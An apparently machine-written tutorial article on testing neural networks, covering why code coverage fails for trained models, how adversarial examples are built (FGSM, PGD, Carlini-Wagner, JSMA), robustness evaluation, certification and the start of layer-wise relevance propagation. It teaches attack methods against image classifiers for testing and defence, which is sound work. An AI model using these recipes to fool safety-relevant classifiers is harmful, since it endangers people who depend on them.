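# Adversarial examples and layer-wise relevance propagation as tools for testing and explaining neural networks

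## Neural networks, test sets and why ordinary software testing falls short

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by a training procedure rather than on rules written by a programmer. Engineers use neural networks to recognise pedestrians in camera images, steer cars and detect malicious files. Before a network goes into a safety-relevant product, somebody has to judge whether it works well enough, and two techniques from machine-learning research can inform that judgement. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, within a small set limit, so that the network errs even though the correct answer has not changed. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides a network's output among its inputs and internal units to show what the decision was based on. Both are now used in software testing because the established methods for testing programs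 are poorly suited to trained networks.

### Layers, weights and scores

A feed-forward network, the basic design, passes numbers upward through a series of layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer above it consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every value from the layer below by a *weight*, adds the products together with a constant called the *bias*, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, write the sum as u = b + Σ w·v, where the v are the values from the layer below. The activation function is often the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. The result is the neuron's *activation*. If ReLU left negative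 numbers unchanged too, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network could only separate two classes with a straight boundary.

The top layer produces one number for each class, called the class *score* or logit, and the network's answer is the class with the largest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which leaves their order unchanged. The weights come from training, in which an algorithm goes through labelled examples repeatedly and adjusts each weight to lower a measure of error. Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that if training happens only during development, the weights stay the same afterwards and the network acts deterministically. Such a network is therefore hard to test for reasons other than randomness.

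### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs (x1 and x2), one hidden layer of two neurons (h1 and h2), and a single output score f. All its biases are zero.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), f = h1 − 2·h2

The network outputs class A if f is positive and class B otherwise. One score is enough for two classes because f can represent A's lead over B. At the input (2, 1), the first neuron gives ReLU(3) = 3 and the second gives ReLU(1) = 1, so f = 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is A.

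The *gradient* of the score is the list of rates at which the score changes when each input changes alone. Around (2, 1), both hidden sums are positive, so the ReLUs pass them through and f simplifies to (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3·x2. The gradient there is (−1, 3). Raising x1 to 2.1 lowers the score to 0.9, while raising x2 to 1.1 lifts it to 1.3. At (1, 2), however, the second neuron outputs zero, f reduces to x1 + x2, and the gradient is (1, 1), so increasing x1 now favours class A instead of counting against it.

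The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the preferred class changes. Where both neurons are active, it is the line x1 = 3·x2. If x1 increases from (2, 1) while x2 stays fixed, the input reaches the boundary at (3, 1), where f = 4 − 4 = 0. At (4, 1) the score is 5 − 6 = −1, well inside class B. Over the whole plane, class A fills a wedge in which x2 is positive and x1 lies between −x2 and 3·x2. This wedge is easy to draw because the network has only two inputs. For a network that classifies images with thousands of pixels, the boundary lies in a space of thousands of dimensions. Nobody can draw it, and the network's developers do not know where it runs.

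### What a tester of ordinary software relies on

Testers can run a program on every possible input only if the input space is tiny. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two main sources for choosing test cases: the specification, which states what the program should do, and the code itself. Suppose a specification requires a program to handle up to a million items, and the programmer has used a fixed table for 100 items or fewer and a different mechanism for more. A tester who reads the code will try 99, 100 and 101 items, but one who reads only the specification would have no reason to choose those numbers.

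Readable code also lets testers measure how much of it their tests have run. *Statement coverage* is the share of statements that run at least once. It is a weak measure, because tests can run the body of an "if" without ever trying the case in which the condition is false. *Branch coverage* includes that case by counting every outcome of every branch. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter for compound conditions. For a rule such as "brake if the obstacle is near and the car is moving", the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome independently. These measures are in everyday use. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes how GCC, which has measured statement and branch coverage since the late 1990s, added support for MC/DC with version 14 in 2024.

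The car industry builds such measures into ISO 26262, its standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The standard grades each safety requirement by risk, from Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, the lowest, to ASIL D, the highest. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) sets out what the standard recommends at each level.

| Coverage | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
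|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Branch | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| MC/DC | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) is among the works on network testing that call these criteria mandatory, which is stronger than the table's wording. According to the binding part, as quoted in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), developers must measure structural coverage and, where it is insufficient, either add tests or give a rationale.

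Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct, and Black and colleagues warn that even very high coverage "guarantees little". Coverage is useful because it shows which code the tests missed. Nellis and colleagues list four reasons why tests based on the requirements may leave some code unexecuted: the tester forgot a requirement, the programmer built a feature that nobody asked for, the requirement was too vague, or no input can reach the code. Identifying any of these causes requires comparing the code with the requirements.

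To judge any single test, the tester also needs the expected result for the input. The source of that result is called the *test oracle*, and the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input is the "test oracle problem". Barr, Harman and colleagues survey this problem for software in general in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Where nobody has automated the oracle, a person must look at each output and decide whether it is correct.

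### What becomes of these supports in a trained network

The first problem for ordinary software testing is the lack of a specification. Developers use machine learning largely for tasks they cannot specify, and Salay and Czarnecki give the example of recognising a pedestrian. People do this easily, yet no set of rules captures the category completely. The training set does not replace a specification, because it is a finite list of cases that is not guaranteed to represent future inputs, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many.

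Neural networks are also hard to check by reading them. A network's code is short and clear, but its learned parameters are numerous and hard to interpret. Gerasimou and colleagues mention two well-known image classifiers, LeNet, with more than 60,000 adjustable parameters, and VGG-16, with more than 100 million. A reviewer who read every parameter would still not find a line that deals with, for example, pedestrians.

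Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of lacking a specification or a readable implementation by reviewing the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. Without a specification but with a readable implementation, about half of the methods of each kind remain applicable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain applicable, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walk-throughs. A missing specification therefore restricts testing in the narrow sense more than an unreadable implementation does. A pedestrian detector usually lacks both a specification and a readable implementation.

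Code coverage is still easy to measure for a neural network, but it is nearly worthless. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. The small network above shows how this happens. Suppose a programmer writes ReLU as a function with one "if" (return the number if it is positive, otherwise zero) and adds a final "if" that prints A or B. The input (2, 1) takes the positive branch in both neurons and prints A. The input (−1, 0) makes both sums −1, takes the zero branch in both neurons, and prints B. These two tests cover every statement and every branch. Because each "if" has only one condition, they also achieve full MC/DC, the strictest criterion in the table.

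Suppose training goes slightly wrong and produces a weight of −0.5 on h2 instead of the correct −2. Both tests still give the same answers, A and B. At (4, 1), however, the faulty network computes 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and answers A instead of B. The fault is a wrong number, and every test executes the line that contains it. In a large network, the same few lines of code serve all the neurons, so a single photograph will normally execute all of those lines. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that coverage measures for learned components must take account of the data, which essentially determine the components' behaviour. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which count neurons and their activations instead of statements.

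The remaining problem is the oracle, mostly because of its cost. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) observe in *Machine Learning Testing* that people build learning systems to answer questions whose answers they don't yet have, so a list of correct outputs rarely exists. Companies commonly pay labelling firms to produce one. Even experts struggle with some tasks. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional may be unable to tell whether a file is malicious without running it.

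Because labelling is expensive, researchers have developed methods that need fewer labels. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks test inputs by how uncertain the network is about them, has them labelled in that order, and stops when recent labels have revealed too few errors to justify the cost of another. On 10,000 small photographs, it found 945 of the network's 1,196 errors with 23.5% of the labels. This is efficient on average, but the 251 errors it missed were all among the inputs about which the network was more confident, and safety engineers would least like to miss errors of that kind.

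Standards bodies have begun to respond. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), covers machine learning in general but not the details of deep networks.

### Where a network fails, and what a decision drew on

Developers of neural networks mostly rely on a *held-out test set*, which consists of labelled examples they keep back from training, rather than on coverage and specifications. Accuracy is the share of these examples that the network classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity it is meant to estimate as the probability that the network's answer matches the true label on an input drawn from future data. Since future data are not available, developers use a sample of existing data, which usually represents future data imperfectly.

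Accuracy is a useful estimate of how often a network errs on familiar kinds of input. A safety engineer also needs to know which inputs produce a wrong answer, since these may be very close to ones the network handles well, and which parts of the input and which neurons produced a given score. Huang and colleagues similarly divide trustworthiness into certification, which establishes before release that a product behaves correctly, and explanation, which accounts for its behaviour whenever someone needs to understand it.

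Adversarial examples address the first problem. A correct answer on the test image at (2, 1) counts as one success whether the boundary is at (3, 1), as it is here, or at (2.01, 1). For example, Pei and colleagues found a self-driving network that correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it. Searching for such inputs also eases the oracle problem, because the tester can reuse the original label when a change is too small to alter the true answer. However, the search only covers inputs close to those that already have labels.

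LRP addresses the second. It starts from the score the network computed, here f = 1, and passes it back through the layers until each input has a share, called its *relevance*. The gradient instead describes how the score would change if the input changed, and Gerasimou and colleagues stress that this sensitivity does not explain what produced the score.

Accuracy cannot supply that explanation either. Let a second network compute g = x2 and assign class A wherever g is positive. Suppose the test inputs are (2, 1) and (0, 1), with the correct label A, and (1, −1) and (−1, −2), with the correct label B. Both f and g classify all four correctly, so the test results don't favour either network. But g ignores x1, and the two networks disagree at (4, 1).

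Salay and Czarnecki describe a practical version, in which a pedestrian detector uses the average pixel value of the image because it happens to correlate with the presence of pedestrians in the available data. If the test set comes from the same source, the correlation will hold there too and the detector will pass. They count a pass for the wrong reason as unintended functionality, and propose that the standard also require developers to analyse why each test passed or failed.

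## How adversarial examples are made and what they show about decision boundaries

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered photographs that an image classifier had recognised correctly. People could hardly see the changes, but the classifier then labelled pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples and made one from every image they tried, on every network they studied, including some of the best of the time.

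### What counts as an adversarial example

Write F(x) for the class that a network assigns to input x, and y for the correct class. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if all of the following hold:

- F(x) = y, so the network was right before the change.
- F(x′) ≠ y, so it is wrong afterwards.
- A person would still give x′ the label y.
- The distance from x to x′ is at most ε, the *perturbation budget*.

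The altered input must also be valid. For an image, this means that every pixel value must stay within the range from black to white. A *targeted* attack is meant to produce one particular wrong class, while an *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong class.

No program can check the condition about human judgement. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give a typical formal definition, whose formula covers only the network and the distance and leaves human judgement to the accompanying text. In practice, testers choose a budget so small that they can assume the correct label stays the same. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify a very small budget by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness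 range, so a classifier should not react to a smaller change.

The budget also depends on how one measures distance. Four measures are common, and they give different values even in the two-input network from the previous section. At (2, 1), the network's score is f = 1 and its answer is A. The nearby decision boundary is the line x1 = 3·x2.

| Distance | What it measures | Nearest boundary point from (2, 1) | Distance to it |
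|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any single input | (2.25, 0.75) | 0.25 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | (2.1, 0.7) | 0.316 |
| L1 | sum of all changes | (2, 0.667) | 0.333 |
| L0 | number of inputs changed | (2, 0.667) | 1 |

With a budget of 0.3, an attack can succeed under L∞ but not under L2. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without both the distance measure and the budget. Tests on images usually use L∞ with a budget such as 8/255, which lets an attack change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

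Random noise of the same size is far less harmful. If each input of the small network moves by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, only 1 in 54 such moves from (2, 1) crosses the boundary, although a well-chosen move within that range does. Szegedy and colleagues found a much larger difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, which made the digits hard for people to read, and 51% of the answers were still correct. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

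Two other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with adversarial examples. A natural error is a wrong answer on an unaltered input, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary photograph. The other kind occurs on inputs from outside the training distribution, which may have no correct class. For example, researchers have produced "fooling images" that look like nothing recognisable but that a network assigns to some class with high confidence. An adversarial example may also be unlike anything in the training data, but it has a correct class, which is the same as that of the input it was made from.

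### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with a slow optimisation procedure. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). Training changes the weights to lower the measure of error, called the *loss* J. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). Taking the sign suits an L∞ budget, which lets each input change by up to ε regardless of the others. If the loss were linear in the inputs, the most harmful change would move each one by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

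At (2, 1) the gradient of the small network's score is (−1, 3). The correct class is A, so the loss rises when the score falls, and the attack raises x1 and lowers x2. The new input is (2 + ε, 1 − ε), and its score is

f = −(2 + ε) + 3(1 − ε) = 1 − 4ε.

The score reaches zero at ε = 0.25, and beyond that the answer is B. At ε = 0.3 the input is (2.3, 0.7) and the hidden neurons output 3 and 1.6, so f = 3 − 3.2 = −0.2. The score falls by 4 per unit of ε because the absolute values of the two gradient entries, 1 and 3, add up to 4. In an image classifier, this sum includes many thousands of entries, one for each input.

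On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused errors on 99.9% of the images for a classifier without hidden layers and on 89.4% for a deeper network. A quarter of the brightness range is a very large budget, which Goodfellow and colleagues defend because the digits are essentially black and white. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63–69% for budgets between 2 and 32 brightness steps. The gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, and a long step can go beyond the region where it is accurate.

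### Smaller steps and shorter distances

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack in 2018. Each round applies

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the attack on (2, 1) passes through (2.1, 0.9), (2.2, 0.8) and (2.3, 0.7), and the score falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. A fourth step would lead to (2.4, 0.6), which Π returns to (2.3, 0.7). Stevinson and colleagues, for example, run 50 steps of size ε/4 from five starting points. The same procedure can also be aimed at an explanation of the answer instead of the answer itself.

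FGSM and PGD test whether an error exists within a given distance of the input, while other attacks look for the closest error, whatever its distance. Szegedy and colleagues had already taken the second approach, looking for the smallest change r, measured by L2, for which F(x + r) is a chosen wrong class and x + r remains a valid image. Because they could not solve this exactly, they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, target) and searched for a suitable constant c.

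Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner improved on this in 2016 by working with the class scores directly. In its untargeted form, their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( Z_y − max Z_i, −κ )

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖ its L2 length, Z_y the score of the correct class at x + δ, and max Z_i the highest score of any other class there. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as the correct class leads, and it stops rewarding further progress once a wrong class leads by κ. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the boundary, and a larger κ demands a more confident error. To keep pixels within their valid range, Carlini and Wagner write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w.

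In the small network, f already measures A's lead, so the attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c·max(f, 0). With c = 0.1 the best change is (0.05, −0.15), which only lowers the score to 0.5, because moving further would add more to ‖δ‖² than it would take off c·max(f, 0). With c = 0.2 the best change is (0.1, −0.3), which reaches the boundary at (2.1, 0.7), the L2 point in the table above. A larger c leaves the solution there. The attack repeats the optimisation with different values of c until it finds about the smallest one that works.

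The *Jacobian saliency map attack* (JSMA), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, alters as few inputs as possible, which is the L0 measure. It computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, and gives input i the saliency

S_i = (∂Z_t/∂x_i) · |Σ ∂Z_j/∂x_i|, where the sum runs over all classes j other than the target t.

S_i is zero if raising the input would lower the target's output or raise the sum of the other outputs. The attack makes a large change to the inputs with the highest saliency, recomputes the table, and repeats until the network gives the target class or the attack has changed as many inputs as it is allowed to. At (2, 1), a version that can also lower inputs picks x2 because the score changes three times as fast with x2 as with x1. It reaches the boundary by lowering x2 to 0.667. Some later attacks choose inputs by relevance instead of derivatives.

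### What a failed attack leaves open

Testers summarise the result of an attack as *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. Networks with the same ordinary accuracy can differ in robust accuracy, as f and g = x2 from the previous section do. f has a robust accuracy of 75% on the four test inputs used there, under an L∞ budget of 0.3 and assuming the labels stay the same, because it fails at (2, 1), while g keeps 100%.

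A network can withstand the strongest attack tried and still have an error within the budget. For example, at the input (1, 2), f = 3 and the answer is A. The gradient is (1, 1), so with a budget of 1.3, FGSM lowers both inputs to reach (−0.3, 0.7), where the score is 0.4 and the answer is still A. PGD from (1, 2) ends at the same point. All along this path x1 is smaller than x2, so the neuron h2 outputs zero and does not affect the gradient. Both attacks therefore miss the error at (2.3, 0.7), which is also within the budget and has a score of −0.2. An attack that starts at a random point within the budget finds this error only if h2 is active there, which happens about 19% of the time. Five random starts would find it about 65% of the time.

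Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet networks, each attacked in two ways on the same 1,000 photographs. For one of them, ResNet-101, robust accuracy was 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under a stronger combination of attacks, so the PGD result was at least 4.3 points too high.

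The error can be much larger if a defence disables the gradient, which is called *gradient masking*. Multiplying the small network's score by 1,000 does not move the boundary, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But at (2, 1) the usual loss, log(1 + exp(−1000)), is so close to zero that a computer rounds its gradient to zero, and neither FGSM nor PGD changes the input. A tester who looked only at these failed attacks would wrongly call the network robust. Defensive distillation, an early training method against attacks, inflated the scores in much the same way, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it with the attack described above, which does not depend on the vanishing loss.

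*AutoAttack*, released by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in 2020, guards against such mistakes by running four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses the difference between two class scores divided by another difference between scores, so multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the loss. The third attack searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published defences, they found lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported in almost every case.

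A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness peculiar to one defence, so evaluators also use *adaptive attacks*, designed with full knowledge of that defence. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, treats the two approaches as complementary and records the best known robust accuracy for each network. Automated tools can look for signs of masking beforehand. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing framework that compares attacks with and without access to the network's internals and applies a threshold of 0.15 to the discrepancy.

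In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also object to the standard procedure because AutoAttack does not show how close it has come to the worst case. They built their own combinations of minimal-distance attacks and compared these and AutoAttack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. On 13 networks not used to choose the combinations, theirs equalled or beat AutoAttack on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. Under L∞, though, AutoAttack came within 2% of the pool's best result on their index for all 13. AutoAttack is therefore a good attack for L∞, the distance that most leaderboards use, but this comparison cannot reveal an error that every attack in the pool misses.

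Testing at a single budget also doesn't show how robust accuracy changes as the budget grows. The small network f keeps 100% robust accuracy up to a budget of 0.25, 75% up to 0.5 and 50% up to 1. If the curves of robust accuracy against budget cross for two networks, which one looks better depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of their 20 networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, moved by at least five places in the ranking. For one CIFAR-10 architecture trained with PGD, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a robust accuracy of 47% at 8/255 and 11% at 32/255, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

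### Why the boundary lies so close

Researchers agree that ordinary training leaves decision boundaries very near ordinary inputs, but not on why. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never hits. This view lost support because later work, described in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), found that adversarial examples fill dense regions instead of occurring as isolated points.

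Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because many small changes to the input add up. If a neuron computes the weighted sum w·x, changing the input by η adds w·η to it. An attacker who changes every input by ε, matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, adds ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, an invisible change shifts the sum by about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, and every weight has absolute value 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015. The argument explains why random noise does so little harm and why even a classifier with no hidden layer is vulnerable. FGSM raised the error rate of one such classifier, which distinguishes the digits 3 and 7,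 from 1.6% to 99%.

For deep networks, the argument also assumes that they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. A ReLU network is exactly linear within regions where the same neurons are active, as the small network is between (2, 1) and (2.3, 0.7). If the assumption held strictly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie in the same region. Instead, the line between them crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. This refutes the strict assumption but not the weaker claim that many tiny contributions can add up, which is all FGSM needs to work reasonably well.

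Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that they call *non-robust features*. In their account, these patterns predict the class in both training and test images, but a tiny change to an image can reverse them. People don't notice them, but a network trained only for accuracy can improve its accuracy by using them. Their main evidence is a 2019 experiment in which they altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A slightly altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels, which it classified far better than chance. Since the visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong labels,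 the new network must have learned something useful from the alterations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes are meaningless quirks of one network.

Other researchers explain adversarial examples by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution in 150,528 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a classifier errs on 1% of them. However the errors are arranged, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, which is small compared with a typical input's distance of about 388 from the centre. The mathematics is sound, but photographs do not follow a normal distribution, and people evidently classify them without being vulnerable to the same changes. The argument also leaves open which changes will work and why a change made for one network should fool another.

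The most recent account explains adversarial examples by how networks store information. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by assigning them directions that are not at right angles, which is called *superposition*. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but activating one by 1 then shifts the reading of each of the others by −0.5. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

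Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 neurons and varied how often the features occurred to change the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They also examined ResNet18, an image classifier, but could not change its superposition directly. More robust versions of ResNet18 were easier to decompose into separate features, which is indirect evidence of the same relationship.

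Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted the attacks themselves. In their artificial task, the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so they could compute the true answer after any change without human judgement. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, PGD changed the input in almost exactly the direction predicted from the interference between classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They then put a narrow layer into larger image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the classes was 0.89 with two dimensions in that layer and 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, even though interference in the final layer explained little about them. The researchers therefore conclude that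 superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

The best evidence for choosing between these accounts may come from *transfer*, the finding that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, examples made for one digit classifier caused a 20.3% error rate in a second classifier with smaller layers, while much stronger random noise caused a 5% error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning similar linear functions. Ilyas and colleagues would say that the networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data. The superposition account predicts more specifically that transfer depends on how similarly two networks arrange their features. Stevinson and colleagues confirmed this in their artificial task, where transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the statistics of the data forced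 separately trained networks into the same arrangement.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The non-robust features account concerns which patterns are in the data, while superposition concerns how a network stores them, and both involve many small effects adding up. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that the data matter, and the artificial task shows that storage alone can make a network vulnerable. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a large image classifier.

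### Training on attacks, and proving that none can succeed

The most widely used defence is *adversarial training*, which includes adversarial examples in the training data with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on each clean input and the loss on its FGSM version, generating new FGSM versions throughout training to match the changing network. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error rate, which was 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise. When the adversarially trained network made an error, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

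Modern versions use PGD and minimise the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples of max J(x + δ, y), where δ stays within the budget.

The inner maximum requires a search for the most harmful change, which training approximates with an attack of only a few steps. For example, Reznik and colleagues' four ImageNet networks were trained against three steps of PGD. Adversarial training therefore moves the boundary away from the training inputs, as measured by the attacks it uses, but another attack may still succeed on a new input.

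A *certified bound* does provide a guarantee, by covering every input within the budget at once. *Interval analysis* is a simple way to obtain one. Around (2, 1), let each input vary by up to ε. Then x1 + x2 is at least 3 − 2ε, so h1 is at least that large, and x1 − x2 is at most 1 + 2ε, so h2 is at most that large. The score is therefore at least

(3 − 2ε) − 2(1 + 2ε) = 1 − 6ε,

which is positive whenever ε is below 1/6, or about 0.167. No attack within that budget can succeed, however ingenious. Yet the real limit is 0.25. Interval analysis gives a lower figure because it combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, although no single input produces both. A certificate that comes out too low is thus a failure of the proof and not necessarily of the network, just as a failed attack may be a failure of the attack. For this input the proof and the attack leave a gap from 0.167 to 0.25, and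 a more exact method could close it.

Exact methods need a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties of a network's inputs and outputs is NP-hard, so in practice the computation can grow explosively with the network's size. They distinguish mathematical guarantees from statistical ones, which carry a stated margin of error. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed *randomised smoothing* in 2019, which gives a statistical guarantee and works with large networks. It adds many samples of random noise to an input and takes the class that wins most often. If a class wins at least 90% of the time under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, no change with an L2 length below 0.64 can alter the majority vote, though it may still alter the original network's single answer.

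Both kinds of certificate guarantee only that the network's answer stays the same around a particular input, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

### How robust the best classifiers are

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The following table gives the most robust network for each benchmark and budget, together with the accuracy of the best ordinary network. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

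| Benchmark and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on about a quarter of the images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to eight steps. The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, so the leaderboard has barely changed in two years.

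Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, as the last column suggests, though part of that difference comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust network's accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under L∞ and 8.5 on ImageNet. A developer of a pedestrian detector would have to weigh those additional everyday errors against protection from changes that may rarely occur without an attacker. The figures apply to classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes, not to models that describe images in free text, where it is hard to decide whether an answer is wrong.

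Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks with high robust accuracy have the same decision boundaries as people, using images that lie outside any small perturbation budget. For pairs of their four robust ImageNet networks, they used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that the two networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

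The networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. Because two networks that always disagree must average 50% agreement with people, the first result shows only that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. A test of 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

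Reznik and colleagues see no conflict between this result and the networks' robustness. Adversarial training controls the answers only within a small distance of the training images and does not directly determine where the boundary runs farther away. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack were not measurably closer to human judgement.

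## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output among the inputs

An attack can show how close a network is to an error, but not which parts of the input led to its original answer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed LRP to explain an image classifier's individual answers by estimating how much each pixel contributed to a class score and whether it counted for or against the class. The paper shows the results as heatmaps, or *relevance maps*. In the maps for photographs of aeroplanes, the blue sky seemed to contribute to the classification along with the aeroplane.

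Many earlier heatmaps came from *sensitivity analysis*, which plots the gradient instead of the relevance. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a picture of a car. The gradient shows which changes would make the picture more or less car-like, while LRP is meant to show what in the picture indicates a car.

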